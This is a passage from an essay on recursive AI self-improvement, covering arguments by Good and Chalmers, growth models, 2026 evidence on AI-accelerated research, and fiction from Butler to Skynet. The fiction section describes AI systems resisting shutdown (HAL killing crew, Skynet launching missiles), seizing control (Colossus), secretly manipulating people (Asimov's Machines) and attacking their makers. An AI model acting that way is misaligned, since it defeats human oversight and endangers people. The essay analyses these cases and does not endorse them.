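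Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses everyone at everything, so his argument does not apply to an AGI that only matches an average person, who could not design an AI. The comparison with a lizard and a baby would extend the argument to such an AGI, but it is a guess based on how small a part of evolutionary history is human. Good acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it probably did not. He also guessed that the intelligence explosion would happen in 1978.

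Making a better machine takes more than the intellectual work of design. Language model developers also need chips, data and experiments that may run for weeks. A machine that was better at design than its developers would still have to wait for those experiments to finish.

Good has only established that the machine designs better than people. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why it could also design something better than itself. People built the machine, so it is no better than the best machine they can design. It is a better designer than they are, so it can improve on that best machine, and therefore on itself, and its successor can repeat the step. The argument works unless the machine is already close to the best that anyone could build, but it doesn't show how large each step will be. If the first successor gains 10 points on some scale of intelligence, the next gains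 5, and each later gain is half the one before, every machine is better than its designer, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points.

A machine that could design its successor might choose not to. Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) assumes that this is impossible, because an AI that wants to improve does best by creating specialist AIs, for the same reason that a factory divides its labour. The AI then has the same problem as its human makers, since a specialist that is good at acquiring resources might use them for its own goal, so a cautious AI could decide that the improvement was not worth the risk.

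### Chalmers's version

Chalmers replaced Good's single leap with smaller steps. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. People will build AI before long, unless a "defeater" prevents it.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
3. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++ soon after, again barring defeaters.
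4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater gets in the way.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) points out that, on this timetable, superintelligence may not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now alive, and that the conclusion is only as likely as the absence of defeaters. The argument is therefore much more modest than that of Good, who thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A rise from AI+ to AI++ over several decades might not look like an explosion.

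Chalmers argues that there will be AI because the brain is a machine, people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and this would produce AI. Some critics hold that no computer could match human thought. He replies that the artificial system need not be a conventional computer, so it could use whatever processes the brain uses. Searle's objection that a simulated brain might lack a mind does not affect the conclusion if people measure intelligence by behaviour. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise do not assume that an intelligent machine would be conscious. The simulation argument gives good reason to think AI is possible, but little indication of when it will arrive.

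The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can improve to produce more intelligent systems. GreaterWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence* reproduces his argument that an extendible method will produce AI, that people will soon be able to extend the method, and that extending it will produce AI+. Parenthood is not extendible in this sense, because it produces human-level intelligence but parents have no way to make each child much cleverer than the last. Machine learning seems more extendible, because developers can add data and computing power or change the training method. A simulated brain may be harder to extend. Engineers could copy every connection without learning which changes would make it more intelligent, and Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. He therefore relies on brain simulation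 to argue that AI is possible, but his argument that people could improve on it works better for machine learning.

Most of the disagreement is about the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers assumes here that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If design ability increased by less than that, each gain could be smaller than the last, as in the example of 10, 5 and 2.5 points.

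In an article for the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objects that Chalmers refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but only by assuming that some measure can assign every system a level of intelligence. Anyone who doubts that such a measure exists can instead ask how much better a system gets at AI research when AI research improves it.

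### The Gödel machine

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that would change itself only when it could prove that the change was worthwhile. One part of the program works on the current task and another searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its own code and hardware, the available information about its surroundings, and the reward it should maximise. The proof searcher tries to prove that switching now to a particular replacement for some part of the code would bring more expected reward than continuing to search. When it finds a proof, the program makes the change.

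The machine can replace its proof searcher too, so it can get better at finding improvements. Because it compares each change with further searching, it doesn't accept a small gain when it would do better to wait for a large one. If its axioms are correct, every change it makes is the best choice available according to those axioms.

Requiring proof protects the machine from bad changes but also prevents it from making most good ones. Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named it, showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine must miss some helpful changes. Even when a proof exists, finding it may take far too long. Many useful changes also have effects that nobody can derive from axioms. For example, a developer cannot tell from the code whether a new training method will make a language model better at biology, and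 has to train a model and test it. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement.

Practical systems therefore use tests instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the software that a coding model works with and keeps versions that do well on programming benchmarks. Some of its changes also make it better at producing later changes. But its developers supply the benchmarks, and a high score does not guarantee a better program.

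Zhang and colleagues find that most loops of this kind soon stop producing gains. In the Self-Refine method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and the improvement levels off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Training successive models on text from earlier ones can also make their output less varied.

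Zhang and colleagues compare this with a threshold that the mathematician John von Neumann proposed for machines that build other machines. Machines below a certain complexity build only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build things more complex. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model must be able to simulate and evaluate its own workings to cross a similar threshold. That may be true of a program improving itself alone, but an AI company also has researchers, experiments and new data to correct the model's mistakes. AI could therefore accelerate the company's research even if no model could sustain its own improvement.

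### A simple growth model

Whether research accelerates depends on whether AI becomes more useful faster than the problems become harder. Let r be the number of times that capability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. As a formula:

C = Eʳ

Here C is capability and E is total research effort, and both start at 1. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so effort per month is proportional to capability.

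To double capability, total effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI doing the research is also twice as capable. The time each doubling takes is therefore the time of the previous one multiplied by:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so the next two take about 5.3 and 4.8 months. The total time stays below 6 / (1 − 0.891), or about 55 months, however many doublings there are. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last, and the total grows without limit.

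| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 6 months | 28.5 months |
| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000 times the capability) | 38 months | 60 months | 148 months |
| Time for 20 doublings (about 1,000,000 times) | 50 months | 120 months | 983 months |

When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate rises with capability and the formula reaches infinity at a fixed date. *From AGI to ASI* traces this idea in AI to Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. No real quantity becomes infinite, and the paper notes that growth in finite systems usually slows long before then, producing an S-shaped curve. Chalmers discusses a simpler version in which only speed increases. If computers double in speed after two years, and their designers run on those computers and so speed up too, the next doublings take one year, six months,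 three months and so on, for a total of four years. He accepts that physics would stop the process, but thinks it could go far beyond human ability first.

In the model, progress can accelerate even as research problems get harder. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.8 times as much effort as the last, but the researchers are twice as capable, so they still finish it sooner. The objection that ideas become harder to find therefore succeeds only if each doubling takes more than twice as much effort as the last.

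The model depends on four strong assumptions: capability can be represented by a single number, research effort rises in step with capability, r stays constant, and each improvement is put to use immediately.

### Bottlenecks and ceilings

More capable researchers do not automatically have more chips for their experiments. If doubling capability raises effective research effort by only 41%, because the experiments still share the same computing power, each doubling takes about 1.26 times as long as the last, even when r is 1.2. Experiments matter a lot in practice. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models.

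A better researcher might make up for limited computing power by choosing more informative experiments or running them on small models. It is unclear how much this would help. Cunningham and colleagues review a study of how well labour can replace experimental computing power, but its results were inconclusive. Other research they cite finds that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and about 2.5 a year on the largest models. Some of the best methods may therefore show their value only in large-scale experiments.

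AI companies can also use the income from better models to buy more chips. This adds another feedback loop, and the two loops together could accelerate research even if neither was strong enough to do so alone. But building data centres takes longer than changing software, and it needs power, capital and permission. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

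Some parts of AI development have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. AI may also be much better at improving some parts than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that process to zero, training still needs half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the parts AI has not yet learned to improve.

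They also think acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones, at least at first. AI learns fastest where results are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics. It could become much better at designing algorithms without improving as much at jobs such as managing a hospital. If so, a system could meet a definition of AGI based on automating research long before it met one based on doing most human work.

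Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the delay between making an improvement and using it in the next model. He defines a reproduction number, like that of an infectious disease, as the gain in research productivity that an improvement passes on, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. An improvement leads to larger ones only if this number is above 1. If it is 1.2 and a new generation of models takes six months to develop, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 20% every six months. Faster research within the cycle cannot raise that limit, so doubling times cannot keep shrinking as they do in the simple model unless the development cycle also keeps shrinking.

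In Burtsev's model, acceleration is more likely when improvements at one company lead to improvements at another. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement at either one leads to further improvements 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1, but the two together can, because 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Measuring each company separately would miss this combined effect.

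### Breakthroughs and the setting of intelligence

A different objection is that AI can improve existing methods but cannot invent the new concepts that continued progress would need. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, asks what objective a program could have optimised to discover calculus or evolution. He accepts that AI has already improved algorithms, including some used to train AI, but compares this with chemists' attempts to create life in the laboratory, which have produced many of the components without getting them to sustain one another.

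The comparison is fair for a system that must improve without human help. It is less persuasive for AI research in general, because researchers can work with the system and supply whatever it lacks. *From AGI to ASI* also attributes most past efficiency gains to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. If that continues, AI could accelerate research considerably before it produced an idea as original as calculus. Klainerman's objection would matter more if existing methods were approaching a limit that only a new idea could overcome.

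Chollet argued in 2017 that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence, because what a mind can do depends on its setting. A person's abilities come from a body, an education, tools and other people as well as a brain. Few people with exceptionally high IQs achieve anything extraordinary, and nobody working alone has designed a machine more intelligent than themselves. Civilisation as a whole develops AI, so improving one brain, or one program, would remove only one of many limits. He also argued that science already improves its own tools, yet advances at a fairly steady rate even though it uses more and more researchers.

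This is a strong argument against a lone program that rewrites itself in an afternoon. But an AI company can give its systems much of the setting that Chollet describes, including colleagues, tools, records of past experiments and thousands of copies to share the work. Improving that setting would then be part of self-improvement. Chip factories, long experiments and other parts of the setting that no company can copy quickly would still limit the process. Chollet's argument then becomes largely about how much these bottlenecks matter, which researchers can try to measure.

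### The evidence of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI accelerates its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Their estimate combines three quantities.

The return to research, which is close to the r of the simple model, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given capability. In the data used, efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

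Next they estimate how much algorithmic improvements raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For research to accelerate, that gain would have to make research at least twice as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

The actual productivity gain per point is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even assuming that nobody benefited from AI in early 2025, the gain is only about 9% per point. On these figures, doubling efficiency would make research just under 1.5 times as productive, and each further doubling would take about 35% longer if people and computing power stayed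 the same.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. This conclusion depends on which estimates are used. They consider the fourfold gain very likely to be an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. But one estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the return would be about 2.1 and the required gain would be only about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the requirement again.

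Most of the other evidence comes from the companies, which have an interest in how capable their models appear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI reproduced about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. They also report that, on longer tasks, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but solved few complex debugging problems.

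Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a model may write a hundred where an expert would write ten. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can become. If writing code takes 70% of the time and reviewing it takes 30%, making the writing ten times faster makes the whole process only 2.7 times faster, and even instant writing would raise that only to 3.3.

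In September 2026 Anthropic published an automation index, which rates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic both reported the figure and used its own models to make the ratings. The company has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible, because even if the tasks Claude leads had taken 26% of the time and now took none, the work as a whole would be only about 1.35 times faster. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly.

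The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. This system falls well short of automating AI research, which also includes choosing what to study and judging the results.

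OpenAI had also reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows how much its researchers use AI, but a company could greatly increase such use and make little extra progress as a result.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers: progress stalls, AI makes research more efficient while people keep control of its direction, or AI takes over its own improvement completely. Anthropic believes it is on the second path, and thinks a stall is unlikely because the curves show no sign of flattening. That is weak evidence, since an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one in its early stages. Burtsev similarly argues that money and computing power can produce rapid progress even when AI's own contribution is too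 weak to sustain it, and that a process that has just become self-sustaining may look ordinary at first.

Better evidence would come from measuring how much each new model adds to research when the number of researchers and amount of computing power stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing power to their teams, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either. They found no public data on how much any company spends on running AI models for its own research.

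## Thinking machines in fiction, from Butler to Skynet

Fiction writers imagined machines that build better machines decades before Good argued that such machines would cause an intelligence explosion. They also imagined machines that could do any job, had goals of their own or became conscious, though seldom all in one story. The oldest examples come from myth. Jim Beall's history of the theme for Baen Books, *Artificial Intelligence*, starts with Talos, the bronze giant of Greek legend who guarded Crete by throwing boulders at enemy ships. Talos was made by a god, but in the nineteenth century writers began to imagine that ordinary industry could produce something similar.

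### Butler's mechanical kingdom

On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer, wrote the letter, which applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines less than four years after its publication. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals, in which the watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. People took the place of natural selection by keeping and improving whatever was useful to them. Butler concluded that people were creating their own successors, and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

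None of Butler's machines is general. A watch only tells the time, and any breadth belongs to the mechanical kingdom as a whole, just as it belongs to Drexler's AI services as a collection. The machines also have very little agency. Butler gives them minds without ambition or unmet wants, and people feed and repair them. They become supreme without needing a plan, because people spend more and more of their lives looking after them.

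Butler's machines also do not improve themselves. He observes that machines already help to make other machines, but says that they will depend on people to reproduce until they develop reproductive organs. He expects them to treat people kindly because of this dependence. He then calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people are already slaves. It is hard to know how seriously he meant this, since the same letter imagines a fertile marriage between two steam engines.

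Butler said in a preface to his 1872 novel *Erewhon* that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The narrator finds a country whose people have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. They chose that number after a long dispute about whether to spare a type of mangle that washerwomen used. A scholar had persuaded them that machines would become conscious. He argued that machines' present lack of consciousness did not rule this out, because molluscs have little consciousness and far more conscious animals have evolved since. He also thought that people could be part of machines' reproductive system, just as bees are part of clover's. Another Erewhonian replied that machines are only extra limbs for their owners, an early form of the view that AI is a tool.

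### Čapek's artificial workers

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour, in a play. *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, an introduction to the play on a Seton Hill University website, says that he wrote it in 1920 and that it opened in Prague early the next year. His robots are made of artificial flesh, which factory workers mix in vats and spin into nerves and veins. In the English version (Čapek, 1923), the factory's manager explains that an engineer designed them by leaving out everything in a human being that does not help with work, such as feeling happy and playing the piano.

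These robots are general in the way an employer would care about, since they can sweep streets, lay bricks, keep accounts and fight wars. A typist called Sulla knows four languages. One robot replaces two and a half workers and costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier. They would do well on Nilsson's employment test, including the manual jobs that software cannot do. A visitor, Helena Glory, refuses to believe that Sulla is a robot and then mistakes the factory's human managers for robots. The play thus showed someone failing to tell people from machines thirty years before Turing proposed his test.

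At first the robots have no aims of their own. They would go on working past noon if nobody blew a whistle, and Sulla does not object when the manager offers to have her dissected. Ten years later some robots do have aims, because the physiologist Dr Gall has secretly made a few hundred of them more like people at Helena's request. One of them, Radius, smashes some statues and says he wants to be master over people. In the play's closest thing to a test for consciousness, Gall pricks Radius's hand with a needle and tells him he will be ground to powder. Radius flinches, trembles and sweats, and his heart flutters, so Gall decides that he is probably no longer a robot.

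In *R.U.R.*, the robots become dangerous when they acquire feelings. They are able to win because governments have also armed them and used them as soldiers, and because they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. The managers hope to control later models by giving each country robots with a different language and setting the robots against each other.

The robots cannot improve or even copy themselves, because they do not know the formula for living matter. The managers intend to bargain with it, but Helena has burned the only manuscript. The robots kill everyone except a builder, who cannot reconstruct the formula, and they face extinction until two of the humanised robots show signs that they could start a new race. Čapek complained that critics paid too much attention to his invention, saying he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". Much of the play is about people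 who no longer need to work and have stopped having children.

### Campbell's chain of successors

John W. Campbell's short story *The Last Evolution* (1932), published in the August issue of the magazine *Amazing Stories*, centres on self-improvement. It is set in 2538, when machines have long done all necessary work and only about two million people remain. Aliens invade with beams that kill every living thing but leave machines unharmed. The machines respond by building F-1, which combines all the sciences in one mind. They speed up its thoughts until it becomes conscious, and then intelligent.

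F-1 immediately builds a better machine, F-2, but wrecks its own generators in the process. F-2 says that repairing F-1 is not worth the trouble because "my type is better", and dissolves it. F-2 soon masters the aliens' power source, reproduces their death beam and makes another machine to coordinate the defence. After the aliens have killed all but two people, F-2 builds a huge power plant and uses it to create a being of pure energy. This being tells F-2 that anything made of matter is inefficient, then tries to destroy it. F-2 survives only because it controls a stronger beam from the power plant. It then makes a second energy being, which is friendly and sends the aliens home.

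This is recursive self-improvement as Good later described it. Campbell also saw that a successor might not share its maker's aims. F-2 guards against this by keeping more power than its creation, which works on the first energy being but could not have worked for long on the second. Campbell never explains why the second one is friendly.

The machines need some human help. F-1 starts from a scientist's daydream about hydrogen atoms, and says that logic could not have reached the idea but can confirm it afterwards. Campbell gives machines perfect reasoning and people a quick, unreliable intuition, a division that resembles Klainerman's later doubt about whether AI can produce new concepts. Campbell's machines remain loyal to people throughout, and the aliens wipe out humanity.

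Beall treats Keith Laumer's series about intelligent tanks, which began in 1960, as a milestone because the first story follows the machine's thoughts. In Campbell's earlier story "The Last Evolution", the machine F-2 is the narrator throughout, mostly referring to itself by name.

### Asimov and the Three Laws

Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroyed their makers, and thought that engineers would build in safeguards, as they do with other dangerous tools. He first set out his Three Laws of Robotics together in "Runaround", a story published in 1942 in a magazine that Campbell edited. In paraphrase, they are:

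1. A robot may not injure a person, or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the Sun. They send a robot called Speedy to a selenium pool, but it runs in circles around the pool and babbles like a drunk. The engineers work out that gases near the pool could damage the robot. They had given the order casually, so the Second Law has only a weak effect. Speedy's makers had also strengthened the Third Law because the model was expensive. The two laws cancel out at a certain distance from the pool.

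The problem is easy to express with invented numbers. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 2, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 10 divided by its distance in miles. The two are equal when

10 / d = 2

which gives a distance, d, of 5 miles. Doubling the danger moves the balance to 10 miles, while a more urgent order with a strength of 10 moves it to 1 mile. The engineers first try increasing the danger with chemicals, which only makes Speedy retreat to a new circle. Then one of them walks out into the deadly heat. The First Law overrides everything else, and Speedy rescues him.

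Taken literally, the Three Laws would have prevented this. The Third Law yields to any order under the Second, however weak, so Speedy should have walked straight in. Asimov's robots instead weigh the laws against each other, and engineers can set the weights badly. The First Law had also failed to help earlier, because it protects people only from harm that the robot can foresee, and Speedy did not know that the engineers' lives depended on the selenium.

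Other stories in the series show different weaknesses. In "Liar!" (1941), a robot that can read minds tells people whatever they want to hear, because it counts hurt feelings as harm. The lies cause greater pain later, and the robot breaks down when the psychologist Susan Calvin makes it see that both speaking and staying silent would hurt someone. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep dragging scientists away from mild radiation, so their makers remove the part of the First Law about inaction. Calvin points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

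These robots are fairly general agents. Speedy's job is mining, but it can also hold a conversation, interpret orders and find its way across another planet. Other robots in the series look after a child or run a power station. They do not redesign themselves. It is unclear whether they are conscious, partly because, as Beall notes, Asimov shows events only through the minds of his human characters. In the stories, engineers install self-preservation as a rule, the Third Law. By Omohundro's argument, Speedy would have had a reason to avoid the gases even without that rule, since a ruined robot cannot deliver selenium.

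In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots take the duty to protect people so far that they forbid anything that might hurt anyone, leaving people with almost nothing to do.

Asimov considered a gentler version in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which four great computers called the Machines plan the world economy. Small problems appear, such as a delayed canal and layoffs at a few factories. Calvin realises that the Machines are causing them deliberately, to remove their opponents from positions of influence. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and have decided that humanity would suffer without them. They hurt their opponents as little as possible, and do not explain themselves because the truth would also do harm.

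The Machines only give advice, so in form they are what Karnofsky called tools. But they choose their answers for the effects those answers will have, and they allow for the likelihood that some managers will disobey. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to prevent this behaviour. In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), by contrast, the danger comes from what people do with a machine's answers. Joe, one of many linked home computers, seeks no power but starts answering every question correctly, including how to commit a perfect murder.

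### Multivac and its successors

"The Evitable Conflict" also gives an early description of people using machines to design better machines. Mathematicians spend years designing an electronic brain, use it to calculate a more complicated one, and repeat the process about ten times. By the end, no human can check how the Machines work. People still direct each step, so this is closer to AI-assisted research than to a machine that improves itself.

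In Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), computers come to design and build their own successors. By 2061 a giant computer, Multivac, already adjusts and corrects itself, because no human could do so quickly enough. That year two drunken technicians ask it whether anyone can reverse entropy, the gradual running down of the universe, and it replies that it has insufficient data. Over trillions of years its successors shrink, then spread across the galaxy and finally exist outside ordinary space. Someone asks each of them the same question and gets the same reply. After the last stars have died and human minds have merged with the computer, it finds the answer and creates a new universe.

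The computers become enormously more capable, but there is no intelligence explosion, because each of the later ones works for a million years or more before it has enough data to build a successor. Later writers often combine the idea that machines could improve themselves without limit with the idea that they would do so quickly, but Asimov separated the two. Multivac and its successors are almost entirely obedient. They answer questions and run whatever people ask them to, and only the last one acts when nobody is left to give it orders. Asimov refers to that computer's consciousness, but says little about what the earlier ones experience.

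### Colossus and HAL

In the 1960s several writers imagined computers that controlled weapons or people's lives. The machine in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) runs America's nuclear missiles. Its designers have made it impossible to switch off, so that no enemy can disable it. It soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection. The two computers begin by exchanging simple arithmetic and quickly reach mathematics that no human knows. When the governments cut the connection, the computers fire missiles until it is restored. Colossus then takes over the world to prevent war, which is roughly the task its makers gave it, and has people start work on a larger machine that it has designed.

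Jones gave Colossus broad ability, agency and a planned successor, though Good had already published his argument by then. Jones left open whether Colossus feels anything.

HAL, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. It also talks, plays chess, comments on an astronaut's drawings and reads lips, a wider range of abilities than most fictional computers are shown to have, but it shows no sign of improving itself. HAL calls itself a conscious entity in a television interview. An astronaut says that it acts as if it has real emotions, but that nobody can know whether it does.

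The National Geographic article *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) credits HAL with giving the public the idea of a machine too intelligent and too human to control. HAL predicts that a piece of equipment will fail, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with it. When they discuss disconnecting HAL, it reads their lips. It then kills one of them outside the ship and turns off the life support of three more in hibernation.

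Beall attributes the killings to conflicting orders. HAL had to report information accurately but also had to hide the purpose of the mission from the two astronauts who were awake, and killing the crew was the only way to do both. This explanation comes from the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film, not from the film itself. Even in the novel, the conflict first leads HAL to make mistakes, and the threat of disconnection prompts the killings. The film gives HAL two motives for self-preservation. HAL says that the mission is too important for the astronauts to put at risk. This reasoning, which Omohundro set out forty years later, requires only a goal. HAL also says that it is afraid as the surviving astronaut disconnects it, a motive that requires feelings.

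### Skynet

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), are about robots that travel back in time from a future war. Skynet, the computer that started the war, never appears as a character in either film. The audience learns about its origins only from two short speeches, which differ in important ways.

In the first Terminator film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, says that Skynet was an American defence computer network, connected to everything and trusted by its users. According to rumour, it "got smart". It then saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided within a microsecond to exterminate them. Reese does not mention self-awareness or any attempt to switch it off.

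Both ideas come from the sequel, in which a captured and reprogrammed Terminator gives a more detailed account. The government gives Skynet control of strategic defence after computers from the same maker have flown uncrewed bombers with a perfect record. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian response will kill its enemies at home.

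Skynet is clearly an agent in this version, because it foresees how another country will react and uses that reaction for its own purpose. In the films it defends itself because it has become self-aware, but the plot does not need this, since Omohundro's argument applies just as well to a defence system with no inner life. Bengio makes a similar point to Stone, that an AI would not have to be self-aware to threaten human existence. He also doubts that AI will become AGI at a particular moment, because its abilities develop so unevenly, whereas the sequel has Skynet become self-aware at exactly 2:14 in the morning.

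Skynet's growth is fast but vaguely described. A geometric rate means multiplying by the same factor in each period. If Skynet's knowledge doubled every day, it would grow more than 33 million-fold in the 25 days before Skynet became self-aware. If it doubled every ten days, it would grow less than sixfold. In either case, the sequel describes Skynet learning but not rewriting its own design, so Skynet may be no more self-improving than AlphaZero was.

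The evidence that Skynet is general is mostly indirect. After the war begins, it designs new weapons, runs factories and uses a time machine, which together would require a wide range of abilities, but the audience sees only the results and never watches it solve an unfamiliar problem. The films show much more of what the Terminators can do. In the first film, one of them drives, repairs its own arm and eye, imitates a woman's voice to deceive her daughter, and searches a city for its target with little more than a name. The films therefore offer more evidence for rating a Terminator on the Levels of AGI scale than for rating Skynet.

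The sequel also gives the same model of Terminator the opposite task, protecting the boy it would otherwise have killed. It is just as capable as before, so it illustrates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis well. In the longer version of the film, the Terminator explains that Skynet turns off its soldiers' ability to learn when it sends them out alone. Skynet evidently worries about losing control of its machines, as people should have worried about losing control of Skynet.

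Murderous war computers appeared in fiction before the films. Beall points to Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, which first appeared in 1963. An alien race built these vast spacefaring machines for a war. Unlike Skynet, they never turn against their purpose, and they go on destroying life after both sides have died out.

### The machines compared

| Work and machine | General | Agent | Improves itself or builds a successor | Conscious |
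|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863) | Only as a whole kingdom | Barely | No, people improve the machines | They have calm minds |
| *Erewhon* (1872) | Only as a whole kingdom | Feared in future | Machines reproduce with human help | Feared in future |
| *R.U.R.* (1920), robots | Yes, at most jobs | With aims of their own only after Gall's changes | No | Apparently, after Gall's changes |
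| "The Last Evolution" (1932), F-1 and F-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Runaround" (1942), Speedy | Fairly | Yes | No | Unclear |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the Machines | Across the whole economy | Yes, through their advice | Earlier versions helped people design them | Unclear |
| "The Last Question" (1956), Multivac and successors | Yes | Barely, until the end | Yes | The last one is |
| *Colossus* (1966) | Becomes so | Yes | Plans a successor | Unclear |
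| *2001* (1968), HAL | Yes | Yes | No | Says it is |
| *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet | Implied | Yes | Builds other machines | Not stated |
| *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet | Implied | Yes | Learns rapidly | Yes |

Only Campbell's story has a clear yes in every column. From the start, then, fictional machines could have some of the properties that people now often associate with AGI without having the others. Čapek's unmodified robots are general workers without aims of their own, and HAL is a conscious agent that never improves itself.

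### What fiction had first

Several parts of the modern concept appeared in stories long before researchers discussed them. Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might replace people as the dominant form of life. Čapek's cheap, all-purpose worker appeared 85 years before Nilsson's employment test and almost a century before OpenAI's charter. Campbell described a chain of machines that design their successors, and a successor that attacks its maker, 27 years before the earliest known version of Good's argument.

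Fiction writers did not have to show that what they imagined could happen. Campbell never explains why each machine should be able to improve on the last, which Good and Chalmers later tried to explain.

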